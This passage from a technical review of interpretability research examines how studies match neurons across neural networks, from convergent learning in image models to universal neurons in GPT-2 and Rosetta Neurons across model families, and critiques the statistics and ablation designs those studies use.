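summed over inputs and predicted channels. The second term penalises non-zero weights, so a larger λ leaves fewer channels in the sum.

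In the first layer, an average of 4.7 channels predicted each channel with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 channels gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372. Li and colleagues concluded that these layers mix two types of code. Some neurons are individually important enough for different networks to relearn them, while other features are spread over a few neurons.

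With the strongest penalty, the error was about 0.5 in every layer, which is apparently the error of a map that predicts almost nothing. If so, the unpenalised map explained about two thirds of the variance in the first layer but only about a quarter in the second. So although a few second-layer channels predict nearly as well as all of them together, both predictions are poor.

In layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether these layers really differ between networks or whether they had failed to find the best map. A mild penalty reduced the error in all five layers, even though a map without a penalty can use any weights that a penalised one can. The unpenalised maps must therefore have been either incompletely trained or overfitted.

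Li and colleagues also looked for matches between groups of channels. They built a graph of all the channels in two networks, linked those that correlated, and divided the graph into clusters with strong links within them and weak links between them. One second-layer cluster contained four channels from one network and three from the other, all responding to green objects. This fits the idea that networks use different numbers of channels for the same function, although the clusters they illustrate are among those with the highest similarity.

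### A stricter test of shared subspaces

Wang, Hu and colleagues defined a match between groups of neurons more formally in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. Let X be a group of neurons in one network and Y a group in the same layer of another. Each neuron's activations over all the test inputs form a vector z. The groups match within a tolerance ε if every neuron in X satisfies

distance(z, span of Y) ≤ ε |z|

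and every neuron in Y satisfies the same condition with respect to X. The span of Y is the set of all weighted sums of its neurons' activation vectors, and |z| is the length of z. Networks A and B in the earlier two-feature example match exactly as pairs of neurons, but no single neuron in A matches one in B.

To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with both complete layers. It deletes any neuron that the remaining neurons in the other network cannot reconstruct within ε, and repeats this until every remaining neuron can be reconstructed this way. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain. Wang and colleagues also looked for simple matches, which cannot be broken into smaller ones. Many small simple matches would mean that the networks match neuron by neuron or in small groups.

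They trained five copies each of several VGG and ResNet networks on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was sometimes higher near the output, which they attribute to the copies having to produce the same labels. It was also higher near the input, where the networks receive the same images and each filter has few parameters. Even in those layers, they found almost no matches between single neurons or small groups of neurons.

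This seems to conflict with the shared subspaces in *Convergent Learning*, probably in part because the test here is stricter. With ε = 0.3, the other network must account for at least 91% of the squared length of z, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If it accounted for 80% for every neuron, every neuron would fail and the score would be zero. Neurons that fail are also deleted and can't help reconstruct others, so one failure may cause more. The conflict is smaller for the middle layers, because Li and colleagues' evidence for shared subspaces came mainly from the first two layers.

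Wang and colleagues leave open whether the low scores mean that the networks learn completely different representations or that subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues extended the search for matching neurons to language models. They used five GPT-2 medium models, labelled a to e, with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. Using 100 million tokens from The Pile, they calculated the correlation between each neuron in model a and every neuron in the other four models, across all layers, for a total of nearly 39 billion pairs. For each neuron in a, they kept the highest correlation in each of the other models.

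A search through 98,304 candidates will usually find some correlation, so the best match needs a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which replaced the layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, and then searched for each neuron's best match among the mixtures. This baseline estimates how well neurons would match if a layer's individual neurons were no more special than arbitrary directions in its activation space.

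The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the four models:

ϱᵢ = ¼ Σₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxₖ ρ(i, k) ],

where m runs over models b to e, j over the neurons of model m, and k over its random mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if ϱ is greater than 0.5. A neuron with an average best match of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.25 would qualify, because its excess is 0.60. With a baseline of 0.40 it would not, because the excess would be 0.45. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold.

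| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 (1.27%) |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 (4.16%) |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 (1.26%) |

The paper gives a count only for GPT-2 medium, but the counts for the other two models can be calculated from their percentages. It gives the share for GPT-2 medium as 1.23%, although 1,253 of 98,304 is 1.27%. Gurnee and colleagues left both numbers in the published version of June 2024. The difference is about 44 neurons and doesn't affect the conclusion.

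The higher share in GPT-2 small is harder to explain. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but regard this as an open question. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but a much lower share. The two models differ in their training data, how they encode a token's position, and whether training used dropout, which randomly omits some values.

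A neuron in GPT-2 medium that matched well in one of the other copies usually matched well in all of them. The gap between a neuron's highest and lowest best-match scores across the copies averaged only 0.049, or 0.105 for universal neurons. The best matches also tended to be at about the same depth, even though the search covered every layer. This suggests that the copies do similar kinds of processing in a similar order, even if few of their neurons match closely.

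### What the universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons tend to have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, measured by the sum of the squares of their incoming and outgoing weights. Training with weight decay penalises large weights, so Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are important. Universal neurons also have strongly negative constants b, which keep them inactive on most tokens. The input to their nonlinearity, w·x + b, is usually negative but occasionally very large, while for other neurons it roughly follows a bell curve. One would expect a monosemantic neuron for an uncommon feature to activate in this way, rarely but strongly.

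Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit, and scores the label by

1 − [ (1 − β) var(v | no) + β var(v | yes) ] / var(v),

where v is the neuron's activation and β is the share of tokens labelled yes. This is the share of the neuron's variance that the label explains, and it equals the squared correlation between activation and label.

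| Family | What activates the neuron | Where in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | One letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it | A subtype of unigram neurons |
| Previous token | A property of the preceding token, such as a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's position in the text | Mostly layers 0 to 2 |
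| Syntax | Grammatical properties such as negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada | Not specified |

Unigram neurons were the most common. Alphabet neurons covered 18 of the 26 letters. Topics are hard to label automatically, so the tests probably missed many semantic neurons.

The copies share fewer than 1,253 distinct roles, because many universal neurons have near duplicates in the same model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. They suggest that near duplicates may reduce error by providing several independent estimates of the same feature. Alternatively, the neurons may share only a common feature and respond to different rare ones. Very few had duplicate weights, which fits both explanations.

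### What the neurons do to the output

Because a neuron's activations don't show how it affects the rest of the network, Gurnee and colleagues also calculated how much each neuron's outgoing weights directly raise or lower the score of every token in the vocabulary. Some neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Others lower the scores of a set, or raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers fell into one of these groups.

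In all five copies, this analysis found that neurons that promote a set of tokens became more common from about halfway through the network, and then neurons that suppress tokens became much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Two networks can therefore have similar proportions of each type of neuron at each depth, even if their individual neurons don't correspond.

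Gurnee and colleagues also changed some neurons' activations to test their effects. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of model a has very large weights but hardly changes the score of any token directly. It seems to act through the model's final normalisation step, which divides the last vector by its standard deviation before the model calculates the token scores. When the neuron activates, it adds a large component to this vector in a direction that the scores barely depend on. This raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the rest of the vector and brings the scores closer together. For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving both scores changes these to 73% and 27% but leaves the order the same.

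When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron at higher activations, the model's predictions became less certain, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. They compared the neuron with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. A neuron in layer 22 with almost opposite outgoing weights made predictions more certain, and GPT-2 small contained a similar pair. But in some cases activating the first neuron more strongly made the model more certain, so the mechanism may be more complicated. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, also describes these "entropy neurons" as having unusually large weights and reducing the scores through the final normalisation.

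Another set of neurons can switch off attention heads. A head divides its attention among the tokens in shares that add up to one, and outputs the average of the vectors it computes from them, weighted by those shares. The vector from the marker at the beginning of a text is usually very short. For the median head in model a, it was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that attends only to the marker therefore adds almost nothing. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the contribution of a neuron in layer 4 to a head in layer 5, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

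These experiments are better evidence of function than correlations are, but they test neurons in only one copy each of GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 small. The first entropy neuron was also found through its large weights, not through matching. To show that matched neurons have the same effect, one would need to repeat the intervention on a neuron's closest match in each of the other copies.

### Universal neurons during training

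Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied when universal neurons appear and whether the model depends on them. They used five copies of GPT-2 small, saved after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of full training), and a probing dataset of 5 million tokens. They calculated excess correlation separately for each comparison between model a and another copy, then averaged the percentages.

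| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share rises during training at every threshold, but it depends much more on the threshold than on the stage of training. At a threshold of 0.5, the share grows by about a fifth from the first checkpoint to the last, while lowering the threshold to 0.4 roughly doubles it. A claim that "5% of neurons are universal" therefore means little without the threshold. The last figure also isn't directly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%. They averaged excess correlation over all four comparisons before applying the threshold, so a neuron with a strong match in only one other copy would probably fail their test but could count in one of Nandan and colleagues' comparisons.

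Nandan and colleagues describe universal neurons as emerging early in training. Their first checkpoint was a quarter of the way through, and most of the increase in universal neurons had already happened by then, so they could not observe when it began.

They also report that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle layers. If the label were assigned at random each time, only about 6% would keep it. However, a neuron usually changes gradually during training, so some persistence is unsurprising. A neuron could also remain universal while its function changed, if it still had good matches in the other copies. A more direct test would correlate each neuron's activations with its own earlier ones and compare universal neurons with the rest.

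### Does the model depend on its universal neurons?

To test how important universal neurons are, Nandan and colleagues set their outputs to zero, a procedure called ablation. They measured the increase in loss and the change in the predicted probabilities. For the probabilities they used the KL divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ],

averaged over token positions, where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of token x before and after ablation. Ablating all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially. Ablating all the non-universal neurons changed them very little.

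This result is surprising because the groups differ so much in size. At the last checkpoint, about 2,100 neurons were universal and about 34,800 were not. Taken literally, the result means that GPT-2 small works almost normally with roughly 94% of these neurons switched off, and that needs independent confirmation. A comparison of equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons would be much easier to interpret.

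The groups may also differ in which layers their neurons are in. Ablating the universal neurons in the first layer did far more damage than ablating those in any deeper layer, so the first layer could account for much of the overall effect. Nandan and colleagues partly address this by comparing the groups within each layer, where universal neurons again had the larger effect. But the groups still had different numbers of neurons.

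They describe no matching by weight norm (the overall size of a neuron's weights), which is a serious gap. Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero removes its activation times its outgoing weights from the layer's output. If two neurons have the same activation but one has outgoing weights three times as large, ablating that one removes three times as much. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights than others in the same layer, including in GPT-2 small. Ablating universal neurons might therefore do more damage just because their weights are larger, whether or not other networks share those neurons.

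A better experiment would pair each universal neuron with a non-universal one from the same layer that has a similar weight norm and similar variation in its activations. If ablating the universal neurons still did more harm, strength alone would not explain their importance. Replacing each activation with its average instead of zero would also help, since zero may be an unusual value for some neurons. Because universal neurons often have near duplicates, ablating them all at once also removes any backups, so the combined damage could exceed the sum of the individual effects.

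Even an experiment that matched neurons by weight norm could not fully separate being shared across networks from having large weights, because both may have the same cause. Every training run tends to learn a feature that greatly reduces the loss and to give it large weights. Matching by weight norm would then remove part of the relationship being studied. Ablation can show that the network relies on a group of neurons, but not that it relies on them because other networks have them too.

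### What correlation can establish about function

A high correlation is good evidence that two neurons vary together on the inputs tested, which gives a researcher some reason to apply one neuron's description to the other, at least for similar inputs. The random baseline makes it unlikely that universal neurons appear only because the search covered many candidates.

But two neurons can be very highly correlated and still respond to different features. Suppose one neuron responds only to a common feature, while another responds to the same feature and to an unrelated rare one. If the rare feature accounts for 10% of the second neuron's variance, the correlation is still √0.9, or about 0.95. Someone who relied on the match would miss that the second neuron is polysemantic. Two highly correlated neurons could also respond to different features that usually occur together, like the fur and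 dog detectors that Olah and colleagues describe. Telling such neurons apart requires inputs that contain only one of the features.

Correlation also compares only what activates two neurons, not how they affect the output. Two neurons could both respond to years, with one raising the probability that the next token is a year and the other lowering it. Gurnee and colleagues found that some neurons that suppress a set of tokens activate more often when the next token belongs to that set, so someone looking only at activations could infer the opposite of a neuron's effect. In the later layers of GPT-2, researchers could test whether matched neurons have the same effect by comparing how they change the scores of tokens in the shared vocabulary. They could then ablate each neuron in its own network and see whether the predictions change in the same way.

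A low correlation is even harder to interpret, because the other network may spread the feature over several neurons, as network B does. In GPT-2 medium, about 1% of the neurons in one copy have a strong enough single-neuron match in the others, but the copies may share more than 1% of what they represent. Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with learned features instead of neurons.

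## Matching neurons across architectures

Networks with different architectures can have different numbers of layers and neurons, split a text into different tokens, or divide an image into different grids. Researchers must decide which layers to compare and which activations belong to the same piece of input before correlating their neurons. Published networks with different architectures also usually differ in their training data, and often in their training task, so if a neuron in one network has no match in another, the architecture may not be the reason.

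### Early studies of language models

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three only learned to copy the English. The models differed in their data and target language but had the same architecture, a recurrent network with 500 neurons per layer. Recurrent networks read a sentence word by word and update an internal state.

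They scored each neuron in the top layer by its highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other models. In an English–Spanish model, setting the 50 highest-scoring neurons to zero lowered the BLEU score (overlap with human translations, from 0 to 100) by 15 to 20 points, while doing the same to the 50 lowest-scoring neurons lowered it by only 2 or 3. This comparison is fairer than Nandan and colleagues' later ablation of universal neurons because the two groups are the same size, though the high-scoring neurons may also activate more strongly.

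One neuron in an English–Arabic model tends to have positive activations on present-tense verbs and negative ones on past-tense verbs. Ignoring sign, its best matches in the other translation models had correlations between 0.18 and 0.69, while those in the three copying models had correlations of only 0.33, 0.19 and 0.03. Bau and colleagues take this to suggest that a tense neuron develops in models that translate but not in models that only copy. Even between translation models, the resemblance is sometimes slight, since two neurons with a correlation of 0.18 share only about 3% of their variance. But a single neuron can affect the tense of a translation. When Bau and colleagues changed the activation of the neuron most predictive of tense in an English–Spanish model, 67% of the past-tense verbs they targeted switched to the present tense, and 49% of the present-tense verbs switched to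 the past.

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, did compare architectures. They ran the same sentences through the recurrent network ELMo and several transformers, which use attention to move information between words. The transformers included BERT, GPT, GPT-2, XLNet and a transformer version of ELMo. To compare two layers neuron by neuron, they took each neuron k in one layer, found its highest correlation with any neuron k′ in the other, and averaged over the N neurons of the first layer:

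(1/N) Σₖ maxₖ′ |ρ(k, k′)|.

This score was high between layers of the same model and low between models. Scores that compare whole layers were considerably higher across models. The highest cross-model scores came from predicting each neuron with a weighted sum of all the neurons in the other layer. Part of their advantage over the single-neuron score is guaranteed, because a prediction from hundreds of neurons can't fit the data worse than a prediction from the best one. Still, the pattern resembles that of networks A and B in the earlier example. Wu and colleagues conclude that different architectures may have similar representations but different individual neurons.

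The neurons Wu and colleagues compared were coordinates of each layer's output, like BERT's neuron 221, so the low scores are weak evidence about neurons inside the layers. Wu and colleagues also point out that models usually share training data only with others in their family, so the data could explain some of the differences between architectures.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, asked how many of a model's neurons are needed to predict a linguistic property. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from all the neurons, with a penalty on the weights that favours small groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons by these weights, using a method from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), and trained new classifiers on increasing numbers of the top neurons until the accuracy came within half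 a percentage point of the original classifier's.

| Property | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic category | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| Syntactic role | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

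BERT and XLNet needed the same number of neurons for every property. Durrani and colleagues still describe XLNet as more localised, because its sets of neurons and layers for different properties overlap less than BERT's. A small set of top neurons isn't always much better than a random one. For syntactic roles, the classifier reached 75% accuracy with BERT's top fifth of neurons and 71% with a random fifth.

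None of this involves matching neurons between models. BERT and XLNet could each need 400 neurons for parts of speech even if no neuron in one resembled any in the other.

Wu and colleagues found that architectures were similar in whole layers rather than single neurons, and Durrani and colleagues found that models differ in how localised their information is. Later summaries sometimes describe this early work as finding similar localised representations across architectures, which neither study supports. The confusion may come from another of Wu and colleagues' results. They measured how localised each layer is by subtracting a whole-layer similarity score from the neuron-level score, and the difference mostly rose towards the higher layers in every model. The architectures therefore share a trend towards more localised higher layers, but they could show this trend even if their neurons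 were entirely different.

### Recurring detectors in image networks

Olah and colleagues had more success with image networks. In several architectures, they found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail beside coarse pattern. They identified these families by inspecting what the neurons respond to, not by correlating activations. Inspection can reveal a shared family even when its neurons don't match one to one, as when one network covers all orientations with ten curve detectors and another with eight. But researchers can find only the families they already know to look for, and they can't use this method to estimate how many neurons recur.

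In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) automatically searched eight vision models for recurring neurons. Five take an image as input. They include convolutional networks and transformers, trained on tasks such as classifying photographs, matching them with captions or filling in hidden parts. The other three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image.

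A GAN doesn't take a photograph as input, so the researchers had it generate 1,600 images and recorded its activations as it did. They then ran the same images through the other models. Each channel gives an activation map, a grid with one activation for each region of the image. If two maps differed in size, they enlarged the smaller one by interpolation. They then correlated the maps over all images and positions.

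They used a rule called mutual nearest neighbours to decide which neurons match. Let NN₅(j) be the five neurons in the other model that correlate most strongly with neuron j. Then

j and k match if k is in NN₅(j) and j is in NN₅(k).

The search for neurons common to several models kept only the GAN neurons that had a match in every other model. It also grouped GAN neurons that were nearest neighbours of one another, so that several neurons for the same thing counted as one concept. A typical search produced about 50 concepts. For images of tench, a fish that people often hold up in photographs, these included the fish, the person's head and hand, contours, shading and skin tone.

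Because every match goes through the GAN, two neurons in other models can match the same GAN neuron and still have little in common. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with the GAN neuron, the correlation between them can be anything from −0.02 to 1. *Rosetta Neurons* also warns of spurious correlations. In one picture of a dog without a visible tongue, a matched pair of neurons activated where the tongue would normally be. They may have responded to the surroundings of a tongue rather than the tongue.

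### Image edits as a test of function

The researchers also used the matched neurons to edit images. They lowered the activation map of a chosen GAN neuron by hand, then searched for a new latent code that would produce the lowered map. This emptied a glass of beer, reduced the water in a fountain and removed food from a plate. Shifting or enlarging all the matched maps shifted or enlarged the whole picture.

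These edits support the neurons' descriptions but don't directly test cause and effect. The search changed the latent code, which affects every neuron in the GAN, so changes in other neurons may have removed the beer. The researchers chose this method because overwriting neurons directly left visible flaws in images from large GANs.

In another experiment, the researchers ran a photograph through one of the image-input models, recorded the maps of its matched neurons, and searched for a latent code that produced similar maps in the matching neurons of a GAN. When the photographs showed dogs, a GAN trained only on cats generated cats in the same poses. Adding the matches to a standard image reconstruction method also raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

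The matched maps must therefore share some information about layout. It is less clear how much the gain depends on good matches, because any extra information about where objects are might help. Repeating the reconstruction with less correlated pairs of neurons would show how much the quality of the matches matters.

### Matches from a single class of images

The 50 or so concepts come from a narrow set of images, such as one ImageNet class (churches, espresso or a breed of dog) or a dataset of cats. The choice of images matters because correlation depends only on features that vary within the set. Suppose a neuron in one network responds to fur and wheels, and one in another responds to fur and windows. In close-up photographs of dogs, only the fur varies, so the neurons have a correlation of 1. In a broader set where all three features vary independently and by the same amount, fur accounts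 for half of each neuron's variance and the correlation is 0.5.

Matching neurons on images from one class can therefore make two polysemantic neurons look identical when they share only one feature. It can also hide good matches. Two neurons that distinguish outdoor scenes from indoor ones would hardly vary over photographs of church exteriors, so small unrelated differences could dominate their correlation. Images from one class also tend to have similar layouts, which makes it harder to tell a neuron for tongues from one for the area below a dog's nose.

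A match on pictures of dogs is good evidence that two neurons behave alike on such pictures. To conclude that they encode the same thing in general, we would want the pair to also match on other classes, such as churches and espresso, or on a mixture of many classes.

### Larger models from different families

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used a mixture of classes and extended the method to language models. They compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also matched three families of image-input models, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. These vision models had 80 million to 5 billion parameters.

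The 2023 method had failed on diffusion models, perhaps because they usually work in many steps, each mostly editing the image from the previous one. The later study used diffusion models that need only one step. All its models are transformers, so it covers many model families and sizes but a narrower range of architectures than the 2023 study.

Language models posed a new problem because different models split text into different tokens. For example, one model might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and another into "unhappi" and "ness". Dravid and colleagues kept only the boundaries that both models share, which here are the beginning and end of the word, and averaged each neuron's activations between them. A neuron with an activation of 6 on "un" and 0 on "happiness" would get a value of 3 for the whole word. This lets them compare any two models, but it can weaken the signal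 from neurons that respond to parts of words. For images, they resampled the coarser grid to fit the finer one.

They used about 10 million tokens from The Pile for language models and 50,000 generated images, spread evenly over ImageNet's classes, for vision models. They also made the matching rule stricter by requiring each neuron to be the other's single nearest neighbour, rather than among its top five.

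For each pair of families, they matched models of similar size and plotted the number of matches R against x, the average number of neurons in the two models. The results fit a power law,

R = c xᵅ,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision. An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more matched neurons but a smaller share of them. With ten times as many neurons, the number of matches grows by a factor of 3 to 5, and the share falls to between a third and a half of its previous value. The language models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that range, these exponents imply 7 to 15 times as many matches, while the share falls to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a theory in which features compete for a limited number of neurons.

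The fits are very close, with R² around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points, and a straight line through three points on a logarithmic plot can fit well by chance. The similar exponents across different pairs of families are more persuasive, although the curves are not fully independent because they share some models. The trend also held when Dravid and colleagues counted only neurons with matches in two other families. In vision, the largest models were matched with different families of diffusion models than the smaller models were, so size was not the only thing that changed along those curves.

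The DINOv3 family is an exception, because its number of matches with the diffusion models did not rise steadily with model size. DINOv3's training includes a constraint that keeps the statistics of its intermediate representations close to what they were earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged across neurons. If so, the power law depends on a model's training as well as its size.

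The matched neurons also didn't follow a consistent pattern by depth. In Pythia and OpenCLIP, they were spread over many layers, though some models, such as Pythia-6.9B, had a concentration in the early layers. This analysis covered where matched neurons are within one model, not whether paired neurons are at similar depths, so it doesn't conflict with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that best matches between copies of GPT-2 tend to be at about the same depth.

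### Nearest matches and correlation thresholds

Larger models have more candidate neurons, so the number of matches might grow with size even if the models had nothing in common. Dravid and colleagues ran two controls to test this. In the first, they matched untrained networks with random weights and found few matches and no steady growth with size. In the second, they matched trained networks after shuffling the positions in one model's activations. Each neuron kept the same set of activations, but these were now compared with the other model's activations for different pieces of input. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again without steady growth.

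The second control is important because mutual nearest neighbours can be common by chance. Suppose that two networks have N neurons each and that all N² correlations are independent random numbers. A correlation produces a match if it is the highest in both its row and its column of the correlation table. The row and column together contain 2N − 1 numbers, so the probability is 1/(2N − 1), and the expected number of matches is

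N² / (2N − 1) ≈ N/2.

If correlations were independent, about half the neurons would match by chance. The shuffled networks had far fewer matches, presumably because their correlations were not independent. If many neurons happen to correlate most strongly with the same few neurons, most of them end up without a match.

The controls make it unlikely that the number of matches grows by chance, but the matches may still be weak. Two neurons match if neither is more strongly correlated with another neuron in the other model, even if their own correlation is low. The following correlations between neurons in two small networks show how this rule differs from a threshold.

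| | Neuron X in network 2 | Neuron Y in network 2 | Neuron Z in network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P in network 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Neuron Q in network 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Neuron R in network 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

P and X are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are R and Z. Q has no match under this rule because its nearest neighbour, X, correlates more strongly with P. With a threshold of 0.5, P and Q would count as recurring neurons and R would not. The nearest-neighbour rule matches R, whose partner accounts for only 4% of its variance, but not Q, whose best partner accounts for about 66%.

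So a nearest match is weaker evidence of similarity than a correlation above a high threshold, though the rule also excludes some close matches. It is especially likely to exclude neurons with near duplicates in their own network, and Gurnee and colleagues found many of these among the universal neurons of GPT-2. Allowing each neuron several nearest neighbours keeps more of them. When Dravid and colleagues did this, the number of matches rose, but the exponents remained below 1 and changed little.

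The counts from the two kinds of study are not comparable because the studies define a match differently. Gurnee and colleagues required a neuron's correlation to exceed a random baseline by more than 0.5, on average, across four other copies of the same model. Dravid and colleagues required a mutual nearest neighbour in one or two models from other families. A larger count in the second study would therefore not show that neurons recur more often across architectures than across random seeds. Testing that would require applying the same rule, with the same inputs, both to copies that differ only in their seed and to models from different families. Reporting the correlation of every match would also let readers apply their own threshold.

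### Are the matched neurons more selective?

Dravid and colleagues found that Rosetta Neurons, their name for matched neurons, become more selective in larger models. For language models, they measured the cosine similarity s between a neuron's outgoing weights and the vector for each token in the vocabulary. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities,

E[(s − mean of s)⁴] / (variance of s)² − 3.

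This measure is zero for a bell curve and high if a neuron has an unusually strong effect on a few tokens. Its average rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, but stayed near zero for other neurons.

For vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. In larger models, GPT-5.4 judged a greater share of Rosetta Neurons to be monosemantic and a smaller share of other neurons. To check these judgements, they asked GPT-5.4 to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the test contrasted strongly activating images with images from the bottom half, and activations in between may be harder to predict. The judgements also rely on top-activating examples, which can make a neuron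 look more selective than it is.

Some difference between the two groups is expected at any model size, because a neuron that responds to one common feature is easier to match than one that mixes several features in a way specific to its network. The gap also widens as models grow, which is more informative, although both measures are only indirect signs of monosemanticity.

The matched neurons in larger models also respond to more specialised text. Dravid and colleagues compared how often each source appears among a neuron's 20 top-activating passages with how often it appears in The Pile. In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics were more common among the top passages, while general prose and conversation were less common. Random samples of unmatched neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the shift did not come from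 training the larger ones on more code.

### The JavaScript neuron

A test on one neuron gives much stronger evidence about what that neuron encodes. Dravid and colleagues chose a neuron in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B that had a match in OPT and responded to JavaScript in The Pile. They tested it on CodeSearchNet, a separate collection of functions in six programming languages, where JavaScript makes up about 6% of the tokens. They ranked all the functions by the neuron's average activation and took the top-ranked ones until they had about 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript portion.

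They scored the selection with F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected. They repeated the procedure with an unmatched neuron from the same layer that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript. They then continued training a GPT-2 model on each selection. Perplexity measures how poorly each resulting model predicts new JavaScript code, so lower is better.

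| How they selected the code | F1 | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 6.73 |
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta Neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The description "JavaScript" therefore still fit the Rosetta Neuron almost perfectly when the dataset changed, but it no longer fit the unmatched neuron, which often responded to PHP, another language used for websites. The two neurons had seemed similar based on their top-activating examples from The Pile, much as a single corpus can make BERT's neuron 221 seem to encode songs.

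This compares only two neurons, and the Rosetta Neuron had the strongest activations on JavaScript among the matched candidates, so it doesn't show that matched neurons are generally ten times as accurate as unmatched ones. The experiment also used only the Pythia neuron. Running the same test with its partner in OPT would show whether both neurons encode JavaScript or whether the match is looser.

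### How much the matches depend on the inputs

Dravid and colleagues also checked how the matches change with the amount of test data. For Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, they varied the number of tokens from 1,000 to 100 million. The set of matched neurons became more stable with more tokens, and they chose 10 million as a compromise between stability and computation. For a diffusion model and OpenCLIP, they varied the number of images from 1 to 50,000, and the number of matches levelled off towards the top of that range. These checks address only sampling error, because all the tokens came from one text collection and all the images from one generator.

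A diffusion model's neurons can be matched only on images that the model generates itself, but these may be unusual inputs for the model it is being compared with. To estimate how much this affects the matches, Dravid and colleagues matched two models that take images as input, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, once on real photographs and once on generated images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set produced about 93% as many matches as the real one. Of all the distinct matches found with either set, about 80% were found with both.

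If the real photographs produced 100 matches, these figures would mean that the generated images produced 93, of which about 86 were the same. About 14 of the original matches would disappear, and about seven new ones would appear. Dravid and colleagues consider this a modest effect, which seems reasonable for images that imitate the same range of subjects. But both runs used the same networks, so the change came entirely from the images. A larger shift, such as from everyday photographs to medical scans, might alter many more matches.

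## Comparing whole layers across architectures and depths

A search for matching neurons misses any feature that is represented by a single neuron in one network and by several in another. Comparing whole layers avoids this problem. A researcher runs the same inputs through two networks, records every activation in one layer of each, and calculates a single score for the similarity of the two sets of activations. The layers can have different widths, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which neurons correspond. But a high score doesn't show what the layers have in common or whether any of their neurons match.

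### Correlation, alignment and stitching

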